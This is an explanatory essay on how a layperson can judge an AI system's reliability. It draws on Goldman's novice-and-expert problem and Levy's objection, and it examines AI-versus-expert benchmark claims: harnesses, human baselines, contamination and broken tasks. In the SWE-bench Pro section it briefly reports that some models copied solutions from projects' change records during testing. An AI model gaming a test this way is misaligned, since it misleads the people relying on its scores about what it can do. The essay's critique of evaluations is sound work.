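# How a layperson can judge the reliability of an AI system, and how AI compares with human experts

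## Judging a source whose answers you cannot check

A layperson in a field is someone who doesn't know enough to judge whether an answer in that field is right. Almost everyone is a layperson in law, medicine and most of science, and many people now take their questions in these fields to AI systems, which reply in fluent prose whether or not they are correct. For example, a tenant wants to leave a rented flat four months early, but a clause in the lease lets the landlord keep the whole deposit if they do. The tenant copies the clause into an AI system and asks whether a court would enforce it. The system answers that a court would not, gives a paragraph of reasons and names a statute, but a wrong answer would look much the same to someone without legal training.

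The tenant has no time to learn housing law before deciding, so they can only judge the answer by evidence about the source. A source's reliability is the share of its answers that are correct, for a stated kind of question and stated conditions of use. Some evidence of reliability is domain-general, meaning that a person can gather and weigh it without training in the relevant field. People have long debated how well such evidence lets a layperson judge human experts, and most of the arguments that apply to the tenant come from that debate.

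### Goldman's problem of the novice and two experts

The philosopher John Hardwig argued in papers from 1985 and 1991 that a layperson who consults an expert lacks most of the expert's reasons and could not weigh them properly anyway. The layperson therefore accepts the answer because of who gave it, without judging its content. Hardwig called this trust blind, but he did not deny that people gain knowledge by it. A patient who believes a good doctor, for example, ends up knowing what is wrong with them. But if the trust is blind, the patient had no good reason to believe this doctor over a quack.

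Goldman's reply in *Experts* (2001) set the terms for later work. He traces the problem to Plato's *Charmides*, where Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from a pretender. In Goldman's more precise version, two apparent experts contradict each other, and a layperson (he says "novice") has no opinions in the field, or none they are confident enough to rely on. He asks whether the layperson can have good reason to believe one expert over the other while remaining a layperson.

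Some philosophers hold that people may believe whatever others tell them unless they have a stronger reason not to. This doesn't help when two speakers disagree, because nobody can believe both. Facts about a speaker can also give the listener a reason not to believe them. Goldman imagines someone resting in a parked car with closed eyes while a voice nearby describes the make and colour of passing cars. The listener opens their eyes and sees that the speaker is blindfolded. The listener has learnt nothing about the cars, but has lost the reason for believing the descriptions. Similarly, a juror who did not see a crime can find out where each of two eyewitnesses was standing and how good their eyesight is.

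For experts, Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that might do the same work:

1. the arguments that the experts give for their own views and against each other's;
2. the agreement of other experts with one side or the other;
3. appraisals of the experts by people qualified to make them, including credentials;
4. the experts' interests and biases;
5. their track records, that is, their past answers scored against what turned out to be true.

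A layperson will struggle to judge an expert's argument directly, because it rests largely on what Goldman calls esoteric statements, which belong to the field and whose truth the layperson cannot determine. He contrasts these with exoteric statements, which the layperson may be able to check. The layperson can still watch how experts debate. If one expert answers every objection and the other never does, that is some sign that the first knows more, even to a listener who cannot assess any of the rebuttals. The listener can then have reasons to think that an expert has good reasons, without sharing them. Goldman warns that this sign can mislead, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are.

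Goldman treats credentials as a form of agreement, because examiners certify people who have mastered the methods and facts that the examiners themselves accept. A source's interests are often the easiest evidence to look up. Goldman cites a 1999 study by Friedberg and colleagues, who compared published reports on new cancer drugs according to who had paid for them. Unfavourable conclusions appeared in 38% of the reports with non-profit sponsors and 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. These percentages alone do not show how much of the gap is bias, since companies may prefer to fund studies of drugs they expect to do well.

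Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of the five, but using them seems to require knowing which of an expert's past answers were right, which a layperson by definition does not know. He answers that whether a statement is esoteric or exoteric depends on a person's position. For example, the claim that there will be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on April 22, 2130 is esoteric for ordinary people in the year 2000, who could only guess whether it is true. On the day itself, anyone outside in Santa Fe can check it by looking up. If someone's claims of this sort repeatedly come true, a layperson can infer that this person has some special way of knowing, without learning what it is.

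Similarly, people who could not have said what would fix a broken air conditioner can see that it runs after the technician's visit. Luck is a poor explanation for many such successes, because the expert had thousands of possible answers to choose from. A doctor who picks an effective medicine, for example, has picked it from tens of thousands. Once a few experts have proved themselves, laypeople can extend their confidence to the people those experts train or vouch for. Goldman still calls his conclusion "decidedly mixed". A juror cannot leave the courtroom to compile the expert witnesses' track records, and most laypeople rarely have such records.

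### Odds and the likelihood ratio

None of the five kinds of evidence is conclusive, so a layperson needs some way to tell how much each should count. Odds make this easy to work out. The odds of an answer are the chance that it is right divided by the chance that it is wrong, so an answer with an 80% chance of being right has odds of 80 to 20, or 4 to 1. When new evidence arrives, its likelihood ratio is how many times more probable that evidence is if the answer is right than if it is wrong. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability, then takes a simple form:

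new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Multiplying odds of 4 to 1 by a ratio of 3 gives odds of 12 to 1, which is a chance of 12 in 13, or about 92%.

An example with invented figures shows why the rule holds. Suppose the AI system gets 80 of every 100 questions like the tenant's right, and the tenant has a check that 60% of right answers pass and 20% of wrong ones pass. Then 48 right answers and 4 wrong ones pass, so the odds that a passing answer is right are 12:1. Right answers fail the check 40% of the time and wrong ones 80%, so a failed check halves the odds that the answer is right, from 4:1 to 2:1, or a 67% chance.

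If right and wrong answers pass a check equally often, its ratio is 1, and passing it should not change anyone's confidence in the answer, however reassuring it feels. Goldman uses the same ratio to show that a second expert's agreement adds no evidence if that expert would follow the first just as readily when the first is wrong as when the first is right. The starting odds also matter. If the tenant's answer had started at odds of 1 to 4, passing the same check would have raised them only to 3 to 4, a probability of 43%, and the answer would still be more likely wrong than right.

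### Levy's objection

Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, doubts that a layperson can supply the numbers the arithmetic needs. He accepts that Goldman's criteria are the right ones and that people use them all the time. But he argues that they fail where people most need them, in disputes that persist among apparent experts and leave a layperson with no idea whom to believe. Applying any of the criteria well in such a dispute takes expertise that the layperson lacks.

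Debating skill is a poor guide to who is right. In the argument over climate change, both sides have fluent speakers with an answer to everything, and a well-prepared industry advocate will usually outshine a scientist who is not a skilled debater. Counting how many experts take each side may not settle the question either, because dissenters often admit that the majority is against them and attribute it to groupthink. To rule that out, a layperson would have to know how much the scientists in a field should depend on one another. Some dependence is healthy, and a biologist is right to accept evolutionary theory partly on trust. But the proper amount probably differs between glaciology and computational linguistics, and only an insider can say where it becomes excessive.

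A layperson who relies on other experts' appraisals must still decide which appraisers to believe. People on both sides of a dispute can have strong credentials. Frederick Seitz, for example, was a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences and an ally of the people who spread doubt about climate science. Both sides can also be accused of bias. Climate sceptics may take industry money, but academic scientists depend on grants and care about prestige, and Levy thinks a layperson who is seriously unsure could not work out which pressure distorts more.

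Levy's argument about track records matters most, because Goldman considered them the most promising way to judge experts. If new brake pads work well, the driver learns that the mechanic can fit brake pads, but not whether the old ones needed replacing. In public controversies, experts may not agree on what happened. Levy cites research on the 2008 recession and on recessions generally. One study estimates at least 10,000 extra suicides in Europe and North America, another estimates more than 250,000 extra cancer deaths in OECD countries, and a third finds that overall mortality tends to fall when the economy shrinks. Deaths are among the easiest outcomes to measure, so if specialists cannot settle how past events affected mortality, a layperson can hardly judge who predicted it well. The tenant could be misled in the same way as the driver. If the tenant moves out and the landlord returns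 the deposit without a word, the clause may still have been enforceable, and the landlord may simply have wanted to avoid trouble.

Levy compares the layperson who tries to settle such matters with an "epistemic trespasser", an expert who passes judgement in somebody else's field. Despite their training, trespassers are usually less reliable than the specialists they contradict, and a layperson knows even less than they do. In practice, he says, the criteria let people extend trust they already have, so they help only people who already trust reliable institutions. Someone who trusts a university comes to trust its professors, but someone who trusts a dishonest institute may check credentials just as carefully and come to trust its fellows.

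The objection applies directly to the likelihood ratio. A person would need to know a good deal about drug trials to say whether a favourable report from a drug company is three times as probable when the drug works as when it doesn't, or hardly more probable.

Levy does grant, however, that some track records are exoteric and easy to understand. He thinks they seldom help, because when a record can settle a dispute, people use it and the dispute ends quickly. This argument is persuasive for climate change, which people have debated for decades, but less so for an AI system released last month, because nobody has yet collected its record on most kinds of question.

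Anyone can score some of the evidence about a source. A checkable question is one whose answer a layperson can learn, now or later, without relying on the source they are judging. Examples are when an eclipse will occur and whether a repaired car will start. If a source gets 80 out of 100 such questions right, the count gives odds of 4 to 1 that it answers such a question correctly, and the layperson doesn't have to ask a specialist for a number. This still takes some trust, because a person who scores answers against an official almanac trusts the almanac. But nobody disputes the almanac, and Levy himself accepts that sound trust is a good way to learn things.

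A harder problem is that the tenant cannot check the answer to their own question without going to court. Any track record has to come from other questions, and the tenant has to decide whether those are similar enough to the one about the lease. If that decision takes legal knowledge, Levy's objection applies again.

### When the source is an AI system

*Experts & AI systems, explanation & trust*, a Cambridge dissertation, models an AI user who cannot check the system's answers on a layperson relying on a human expert. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (2026), a Virginia Tech thesis, similarly compares choosing among AI "pseudoexperts" to choosing among human ones. The comparison is useful, but an AI system offers some kinds of evidence that a human expert does not, and lacks some that a human expert offers.

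Before relying on an AI system, the tenant can test it in ways they could not test a lawyer. In an afternoon, and for little money, they can give it a hundred test questions and ask it the same question ten times without it remembering its earlier answers. The tenant can then collect the kind of record that Goldman's juror had no chance to get.

But the record may be out of date, because developers often replace their systems, sometimes under the same product name. A score from last spring may belong to a version that no longer runs. Goldman allowed that confidence in a proven expert can extend to that expert's trainees. Extending it from one version of a system to the next is a similar but riskier inference, since an update can improve some answers and make others worse. The system also has no licence that a professional body could take away and no former clients whose cases the tenant could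 look into.

Goldman's other kinds of evidence also work differently for an AI system. A language model can usually write a smooth case for either side of a question, so the paragraph of reasons about the lease is weak evidence that the conclusion is right. A company that publishes test results for a system it sells has much the same conflict of interest as a drug company that pays for a study of its own drug.

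Philosophers disagree over what kind of source an AI system is. *Experts or Authorities?* (Ferrario, Facchini and Termine, 2024) argues that an AI system cannot be an expert because it lacks the understanding and intellectual abilities that expertise requires, but that a system combined with a person who has mastered its use can be. *New Publication*, a notice from IBME, a bioethics institute in Zurich, summarises the paper as saying that AI systems on their own, including language models, can have at most weak authority, and only in certain contexts. The possibility of a combined expert is little help to the tenant, who has no legal knowledge to contribute.

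Eloïse Boisseau is also wary of comparing AI with experts. In *Experts in paper, carbon and silicon*, a talk at the Collège de France, she discusses AI systems as "epistemic technologies" and objects to presenting them as making decisions or issuing diagnoses. In 2026 she published an argument against the analogy itself. In *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, Majszak and Sartori (2026) reply that the analogy was meant to show only that AI could be a source of epistemic authority and trust, not to prove that it is an expert. They add that something can be both a scientific instrument and an expert.

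Part of the disagreement is about what "trust" means. Koskinen, in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, notes that philosophers who write about trust in science generally mean something we can place only in agents who can take responsibility for their choices. An AI system cannot answer for bad advice, as a lawyer may have to. This matters a great deal if the tenant loses the deposit and wants redress, but it has less to do with whether the answer about the clause is correct.

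Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, asks what entitles scientists to rely on deep learning, the technique behind current AI systems. People rely on a mercury thermometer because it works by a dependable physical process, and on a computer simulation because they know the principles it carries out. They rely on an expert because they believe the expert has good reasons that somebody could examine. Duede argues that deep learning fits none of these patterns, because nobody can tell from a trained model what rules it follows or where those rules stop working.

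Duede also thinks that past success is not enough by itself. A model may do very well on test cases and then fail in use, where rare cases can be more common than the test suggested, and two models with equal scores may behave quite differently in use. He thinks that scientists can be justified in relying on AI, on grounds that philosophers have yet to work out. But his argument limits what a layperson can infer from a test score. A high score on bar-exam questions is evidence of how well a system answers such questions, but not necessarily of how well it will interpret one clause in the tenant's lease under local law.

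## Reading a published comparison between AI and human experts

The tenant hasn't tested the AI system, but other people may have. Companies, universities and newspapers often report that a system has matched or beaten doctors, lawyers or programmers on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The claim depends on a human baseline, which is the measured performance of people on the same tasks. Suppose the tenant reads that the system they used "outperforms lawyers" at interpreting contracts. Before this raises their confidence, they can ask seven questions about the published report, none of which requires legal training.

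Many benchmarks have no human comparison. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 specialists reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks published at six leading conferences up to 2024. Only 32.4% of the papers included a human baseline, 53.4% gave evidence that the benchmark measured what its makers said it measured, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These percentages are approximate because reviewers who coded the same 46 papers agreed only moderately. The sample also leaves out tests that companies publish without peer review.

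### Which system, and with what settings?

A good comparison gives the exact version of the AI system, how much reasoning the testers allowed it, and what tools and memory it had, rather than only a product name and a score.

In September 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra received two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with a harness that uses features OpenAI designed for its own models. A harness is the software that passes each game to the model and returns its moves. In the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write for itself. The other harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one step to the next and condenses long sessions so that earlier work stays available. With that harness,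 Astra scored 96.7% even when its reasoning effort was set to "none", well above its best score in the standard one.

Both scores are genuine, but comparing models is misleading when their scores come from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news coverage, including TNW's own, set Astra's 99.9% beside 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%, which is still eight times as high but far from perfect. For someone deciding whether to rely on Astra, the more useful score is the one from the set-up closest to the product they will use, though it may be hard to find out which one that is.

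### Which people, and under what conditions?

The report should also give the number of people in the baseline and their qualifications, time limit, tools and pay. "Human average" or "expert level" with no further detail is not enough. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for how developers report tests of chemical and biological risk, cites Wei and colleagues (2025) for the complaint that some model reports claim scores above the human average without defining whose average it is.

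When reports do give details about the human participants, they are sometimes few or hurried. The baseline in *ARFBench* (2026), a test of diagnosing software failures from charts, came from four researchers at one company, two of whom were not experts in the subject. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) recruited 424 online workers, who averaged about three minutes a question. They could also use AI tools as long as they didn't rely on them exclusively, so human scores collected this way partly reflect the AI's performance.

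Researchers sometimes state such limits openly. In *K-BrowseComp* (2026), a test of finding facts on Korean websites, four native speakers shared 60 questions, with one attempt and at most 30 minutes for each. The paper states that the results do not measure what people could do with unlimited time, specialised tools or help from colleagues. A headline such as "AI beats Korean speakers at web research" would omit these limits.

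Time limits can reverse a result. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of AI research tasks on which the best AI systems of the time scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours, but the humans scored twice as high as the systems when both had 32 hours.

The tools experts can use matter as much as the time they have. Margondai and colleagues also discuss a 2025 study in which a Microsoft system diagnosed 80% to 85.5% of 304 published hospital cases correctly, while 21 physicians averaged 20%. The physicians were generalists, and the researchers did not let them use search engines or consult colleagues. The cases were also unusually hard. The study is evidence that the system beats unaided generalists on rare and puzzling cases, but it doesn't show that the system would beat the doctor a patient would see.

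Some studies compare AI with a stronger human baseline. For *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (2026), a test of protein design, researchers recruited 11 people with a PhD or at least five years of equivalent experience, checked their CVs and publications, and gave them one to four hours per task with standard software. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) set a still stronger baseline in *TasteVal*, which measures how well AI systems plan experiments in AI research. They recruited 24 experts to attempt the same eight tasks as the AI systems, and paid each expert to spend 4 to 16 hours reading up on the field beforehand. People and AI systems had the same computing budget and coding assistant. At least two experts tried each task, and only the best attempt counted. Even so, the experts needed an estimated 2.3 times as much computing time as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same results. The 95% confidence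 interval was 1.15 to 4.37, so the AI's advantage could be slight or more than fourfold.

Even a careful baseline is easy to misread. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for the model, quotes Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize saying that Astra was "effectively reaching human parity" on ARC-AGI-3. The humans were members of the public who hadn't been selected for skill at puzzles. According to *VISTA* (2026), which summarises the study, 486 people took part, and ten tried each game, with a 30-minute limit. The organisers kept a game only if at least two people finished it. Their claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore follows partly from how they chose the games, and most people might fail many of them. The standard for Astra, however, was the median number of moves among people who completed a level, which leaves out everyone who got stuck. "Parity" here means playing in as few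 moves as ordinary people who succeeded at a new game, rather than matching experts.

### How reliable are the experts?

An AI system can also beat fully qualified experts and still be unreliable, if the experts are poor at the task. If experts get 55% of a set of yes-or-no questions right and the system gets 60%, the system has beaten them but is still wrong four times in ten. A reader should therefore check the scores as well as the ranking.

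*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) summarises psychologists' main findings on when experts deserve confidence. Kahneman and Klein concluded in 2009 that expert intuition is sound under two conditions. The field must have regular patterns that a person can learn, and the expert must have practised for a long time with feedback on their judgements. Shanteau had reached a similar view in 1992, and also concluded that experts do best on problems they can break into parts and check against clear standards.

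Long-range political prediction doesn't meet these conditions, and Tetlock found in 2005 that expert judgement tends to be unreliable there. In his later work, forecasters who used structured methods and regularly compared their forecasts with results did much better than experts relying on unstructured judgement. Housing lawyers' expertise could vary in the same way in the tenant's problem. A lawyer who argues about deposit clauses in court every month learns how judges rule on them, but one who only writes letters to landlords may never find out whether the advice was right.

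Goldfarb and colleagues suggest that diagnosis, legal reasoning and financial risk assessment "arguably" include many tasks that meet the conditions. They write for Forum AI, which builds tests of AI systems out of expert judgement and so has a reason to think well of it. But they also report that researchers, starting with Meehl in 1954, have repeatedly found that simple mechanical rules often outperform clinicians who judge without a fixed procedure. Where that is true, an AI system can beat the clinicians without being very good, so a good study will also compare it with a simple rule. *ARFBench* does this with two trivial strategies, guessing at random and always picking the most common right answer for that type of question.

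### Who chose and graded the tasks?

The choice of tasks can favour either side. Part of *K-BrowseComp* consists of synthetic questions selected because AI systems failed them. People did better on a sample of these than on the ordinary questions, but this is weak evidence about people and AI in general, since nobody had removed the questions that people found hard. Tasks chosen for convenience can mislead in subtler ways. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score would not predict how well a system handles larger numbers. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks in their review used complete real-world tasks.

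Ideally, qualified people grade all the answers without knowing which came from a person. *EuroExec* (2026), a set of business decisions, used this method for only 33 of its 413 questions. It is a bad sign if the developer graded its own system's work or if the report does not identify the graders.

Graders and answer keys can also be wrong. Margondai and colleagues cite an estimate that 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, have errors in the official answers. A candidate who answered those questions correctly would lose marks.

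A more serious case is SWE-bench Pro, which tests whether AI systems can make changes to real software. In eight months the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI then audited it and reported in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks were broken. An automatic filter first picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents examined these in detail, and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 to be broken. In a separate review, with five experienced software engineers assigned to each task, the engineers judged 249 to be broken.

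Some of the broken tasks had tests so strict that they rejected working solutions, or tests that checked for requirements missing from the instructions. Others had misleading instructions, or tests so limited that an incomplete solution could pass. These flaws distort scores in both directions. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a system that passed all the sound tasks and none of the broken ones would score 70%. To reach 80.3%, it would also have to pass about a third of the broken ones.

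Anyone can do that sum now, but only people who could read the code could find the flaws. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a separate audit by one programmer, who judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable as written. Some required the exact names that the original programmers had given to parts of the code. The writer says a system could pass these only by guessing the names or by having memorised the programmers' work.

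### Had the system seen the questions?

Language models learn from large amounts of text, much of it from the internet. A benchmark is contaminated if its questions or answers were in that text. A system that has memorised the answers will score well whether or not it can answer new questions. A high score is then almost as likely if the system is unreliable as if it is reliable, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

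Bean and colleagues point out that contamination is likely even when developers act in good faith. Developers also tune their methods to do better on popular tests, which has a similar effect over time. The usual sign is a lower score on new problems of the same kind. Systems did significantly worse, for example, when researchers wrote new problems like those in GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems.

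Software benchmarks are especially prone to contamination because their tasks come from public projects whose solutions are online. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* warned that an older benchmark was increasingly contaminated and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, a recommendation OpenAI withdrew after its audit. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI systems, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. Those records were available during the test, so the models did not need to have memorized the answers.

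The best safeguard against contamination is to use tasks that are new when the system attempts them, like the problems at an international mathematics olympiad. The next best is to keep the tasks secret, which is why Jaffe and Sherburn don't release theirs. But secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to find faults in a test. They could find the faults in SWE-bench Pro only by reading its public tasks. If a test has been online for years and the report doesn't mention contamination, that is a bad sign.

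### Did the scoring weigh errors by harm?

Most benchmarks count mistakes without weighting them by the harm they would cause. In Bean and colleagues' review, 81.3% of benchmarks relied at least partly on exact matching, which marks an answer right only if it matches the key.

A comparison that only counts mistakes can mislead, because some mistakes do more harm than others. Suppose an AI system and a group of lawyers each answer 1,000 questions about leases, and the system gets 50 wrong and the lawyers 80. If 20 of the system's mistakes would each cost a tenant a £2,000 deposit and the other 30 would cost £50 each, the total loss is £41,500. If only 5 of the lawyers' mistakes would cost £2,000 each and the other 75 would cost £50 each, their total is £13,750, about a third of the system's, even though they made more mistakes.

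Some evaluators report different kinds of error separately. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports a "hallucination rate", which measures how often a system gives a wrong answer when it should have admitted that it didn't know. This rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while the share of questions answered correctly rose by only four points. A reader who saw only the accuracy figures would miss most of the improvement, and wouldn't know that Astra still gave a wrong answer about half the time when it didn't have the right one. A confident wrong answer is usually worse for a layperson than no answer, because they can't spot the mistake and may not think to ask anyone else.

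### Who ran and paid for the study?

Developers produce many of the best-known comparisons themselves. The Microsoft diagnosis study, for example, came from people connected with the company that built the system. Margondai and colleagues give less weight to developers' comparisons than to results that outsiders certify, such as a Google system's gold-medal score of 35 out of 42 at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, which the organisers confirmed.

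A developer can mislead readers without falsifying anything. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard, describes companies testing several variants of a model to do well on a particular benchmark, and comparing their new models with competitors' outdated scores. It also gives examples from other industries: Volkswagen manipulated emissions tests, and Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. To address this, the standard sets 28 criteria for disclosure, covering details such as the model version, the graders, the number of runs and the recruitment of the human baseline. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with the standard, and found many details given inconsistently and a few in none of the reports. But a report could meet every criterion and still describe a badly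 flawed evaluation, as *STREAM (ChemBio)* acknowledges.

A finding can go against a publisher's interests in one way and serve them in another. In its audit of SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI admitted that its recommendation had been a mistake, which is some reason to believe the audit. But OpenAI also sells coding systems, and a finding that many tests reject good work makes those systems' failures look less serious. The separate audit on LessWrong helps because it reached a broadly similar conclusion and its author, as far as the post shows, doesn't sell any of the models in question.

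### What an endorsement certifies

Most people will never read a study closely enough to ask these questions. They rely on someone else to vouch for the system, and even unfounded claims can influence them. Chu, Karcz and colleagues (2025), in *User Judgment of an AI Model is Biased by its Description*, gave people a simulated job-interview trainer and varied the description of the AI model behind it. People told that the model was advanced agreed more with its feedback, and were more willing to act on it, than people told that it was basic. A seller can call any product advanced, so the label isn't evidence that its answers are right.

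Tests by outside evaluators are better evidence than a developer's own. Artificial Analysis ranked Astra joint first with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on its general index, but reported that Astra did worse than its predecessor on a set of professional tasks. Such a ranking means that one organisation put many systems through the same tests, and readers have to judge whether those tests resemble their own question. Some evaluators are also more independent than others. ARC Prize's verdict appeared on OpenAI's launch page, so ARC Prize must have had access to Astra before its release, and an evaluator who needs early access has some reason to stay on good terms with the developer.

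When an AI system passes a licensing exam, the result shows only that it answered enough of its questions correctly. A human lawyer or doctor also needs years of study and usually supervised work to qualify. Exam-setters also rely on facts about people that may not hold for AI systems. They seldom ask the same question in several wordings, because a person who understands it can usually answer all of them, but Bean and colleagues note that language models can be sensitive to small changes of wording.

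A regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration reviews a particular medical device for a stated use, such as flagging possible strokes on brain scans. Approval for that use doesn't show whether a general chatbot answers questions about headaches reliably. Many devices reach the American market because the maker shows that they are substantially equivalent to one already on sale, which doesn't always require a new clinical trial.

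Illinois and one other American state passed laws about auditing AI in 2026. Illinois's SB 315, which is about catastrophic risks, requires the largest developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028 at the earliest. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the auditor examines whether the developer has complied with the Act and whether its internal controls are adequate. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds that auditors must have shown expertise in the safety of advanced models, and that the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report. A clean audit would therefore be evidence that a company follows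 its safety procedures, but not that its system answers questions about leases correctly.

California's governor signed two AI bills in September. CIO Dive reports that SB 813 sets out how third-party organisations can check AI systems for compliance with state law, and that AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. The register covers auditors and does not directly assess the systems they audit.

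### Choosing whom to believe about the experts

Levy argued that a layperson who relies on appraisals must still decide which appraisers to trust, and so faces the original problem again. California's register of auditors is a good example. A user who doubts a system can turn to an auditor, and one who doubts the auditor can turn to the state that registered them, but this helps only users who already trust the state.

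In the spring of 2026, OpenAI was recommending the benchmark SWE-bench Pro, while a lone programmer on a forum was calling many of its tasks unsolvable. OpenAI had far better credentials, but the programmer was closer to the truth. A layperson would have had to understand the tests to see that at the time.

The mix-up over Astra's scores was different, because anyone who looked could see that the 99.9% and the 7.8% came from set-ups with different names, and could conclude without knowing anything about AI that the comparison was unfair. A layperson can answer several of the seven questions in the same way, by reading how many people were in the baseline, how long they had, whether they could use a search engine, and who paid. It usually takes an expert to judge whether the tasks were sound and the official answers correct, so Levy's objection stands on those points.

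This makes the questions more useful for exposing weak claims than for confirming strong ones. If the claim that the system "outperforms lawyers" rests on a test of four lawyers who had ten minutes each and whose answers were graded by the developer, the tenant can disregard it without knowing any law. If it rests on a test of thirty housing lawyers who had a full day, with outside graders who didn't know whose answers they were reading, the tenant has good reason to take it seriously, but is still trusting the graders to know when a deposit clause is enforceable.

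## AI and experts in mathematics, software and forecasting

In some fields, people can check an answer without asking an expert. A computer can compare a number with an answer key or run a program to see whether it works, and anyone can check a rain forecast by waiting to see whether it rains. Experts usually write the questions and answer keys, so a reader still has to place some trust in them, but doesn't have to rely on a panel to grade each answer, as the tenant does with a comparison of lawyers.

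Much of AI's recent progress in coding and mathematics has come from reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for successful answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that the method is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm. AI systems may therefore do better in mathematics than in law, where a computer can't easily mark a model's answers during training.

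### Mathematics

FrontierMath is a set of original problems that mathematicians wrote for the research organisation Epoch AI. The hardest level, Tier 4, began with 50 problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, these can take experts weeks to solve. Each problem has a definite answer, often a whole number or a formula, which a program checks against the answer key.

In July 2025 the best AI system solved about 5% of the problems in FrontierMath's Tier 4, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025) gives 6.3%, a difference of less than one problem. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro later reached 13%, and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro.

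In June 2026 Epoch AI released *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, which corrects 12 of the benchmark's 50 problems and removes another 7, leaving 43. On this version GPT-5.5 scored about 75% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 88%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. In September QbitAI reported 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI has published two of the 43 problems and normally scores models on the other 41, so 97.6% corresponds to 40 of 41 correct.

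Some of the rise since 2025 may come from the corrections, but GPT-5.5 and Astra were both tested on the corrected version, so the corrections can't explain the gap between them.

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 private problems in the original Tier 4, with their solutions. If its models had learnt those solutions, they should have done better on those 28 problems than on the others. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of them and 55% of the problems that Epoch AI had kept back, though with so few problems the difference could be due to chance.

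None of these scores has a human baseline for Tier 4. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes the nearest comparison, a 2025 competition at MIT on easier FrontierMath problems. About forty strong mathematics students and specialists, in eight teams, had four and a half hours to solve 23 problems, with internet access but no AI tools. The average team solved 19% of the problems, and 35% were solved by at least one team. The AI system o4-mini solved 22%.

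The human score of 19% is probably too low for a well-chosen team, because no team had specialists in all four of the advanced subjects. The 35% figure is probably too high, because it counts a problem as solved if any of eight teams solved it, which gives people eight tries to the AI's one. The time limit may also have lowered the human scores. Astra scored far above both figures on harder problems, but nobody has measured what a team of the right specialists would score on Tier 4 with several weeks to work.

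It is also hard to tell from a correct answer how the system found it. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* includes comments from mathematicians whose problems AI systems had solved. One was impressed, while another said the solutions to his two problems were valid but used numerical shortcuts he hadn't intended.

Astra has done much worse on problems that nobody had solved before. On 1 September 2026, Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* introduced a benchmark of 68 open problems from the many hundreds posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, chose those he considered important and difficult. A system has to write its proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Each of five models had one attempt at each problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. Astra solved 2 of the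 68 (3%), and the other four solved none.

Epoch AI also gave Astra more attempts with larger budgets, and Astra solved three more problems. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000. Astra solved one problem in all six attempts but two others only once in three attempts, so a single attempt can understate or overstate what it can do.

In August 2026 no mathematician had solved any of the 68 problems, so the 3% does not show that human experts did better than AI. The Lean requirement also adds work that mathematicians usually skip. When an OpenAI model settled a different Erdős problem, its proof in ordinary prose took 18 pages, while the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to include a proof of an earlier theorem that a paper could cite.

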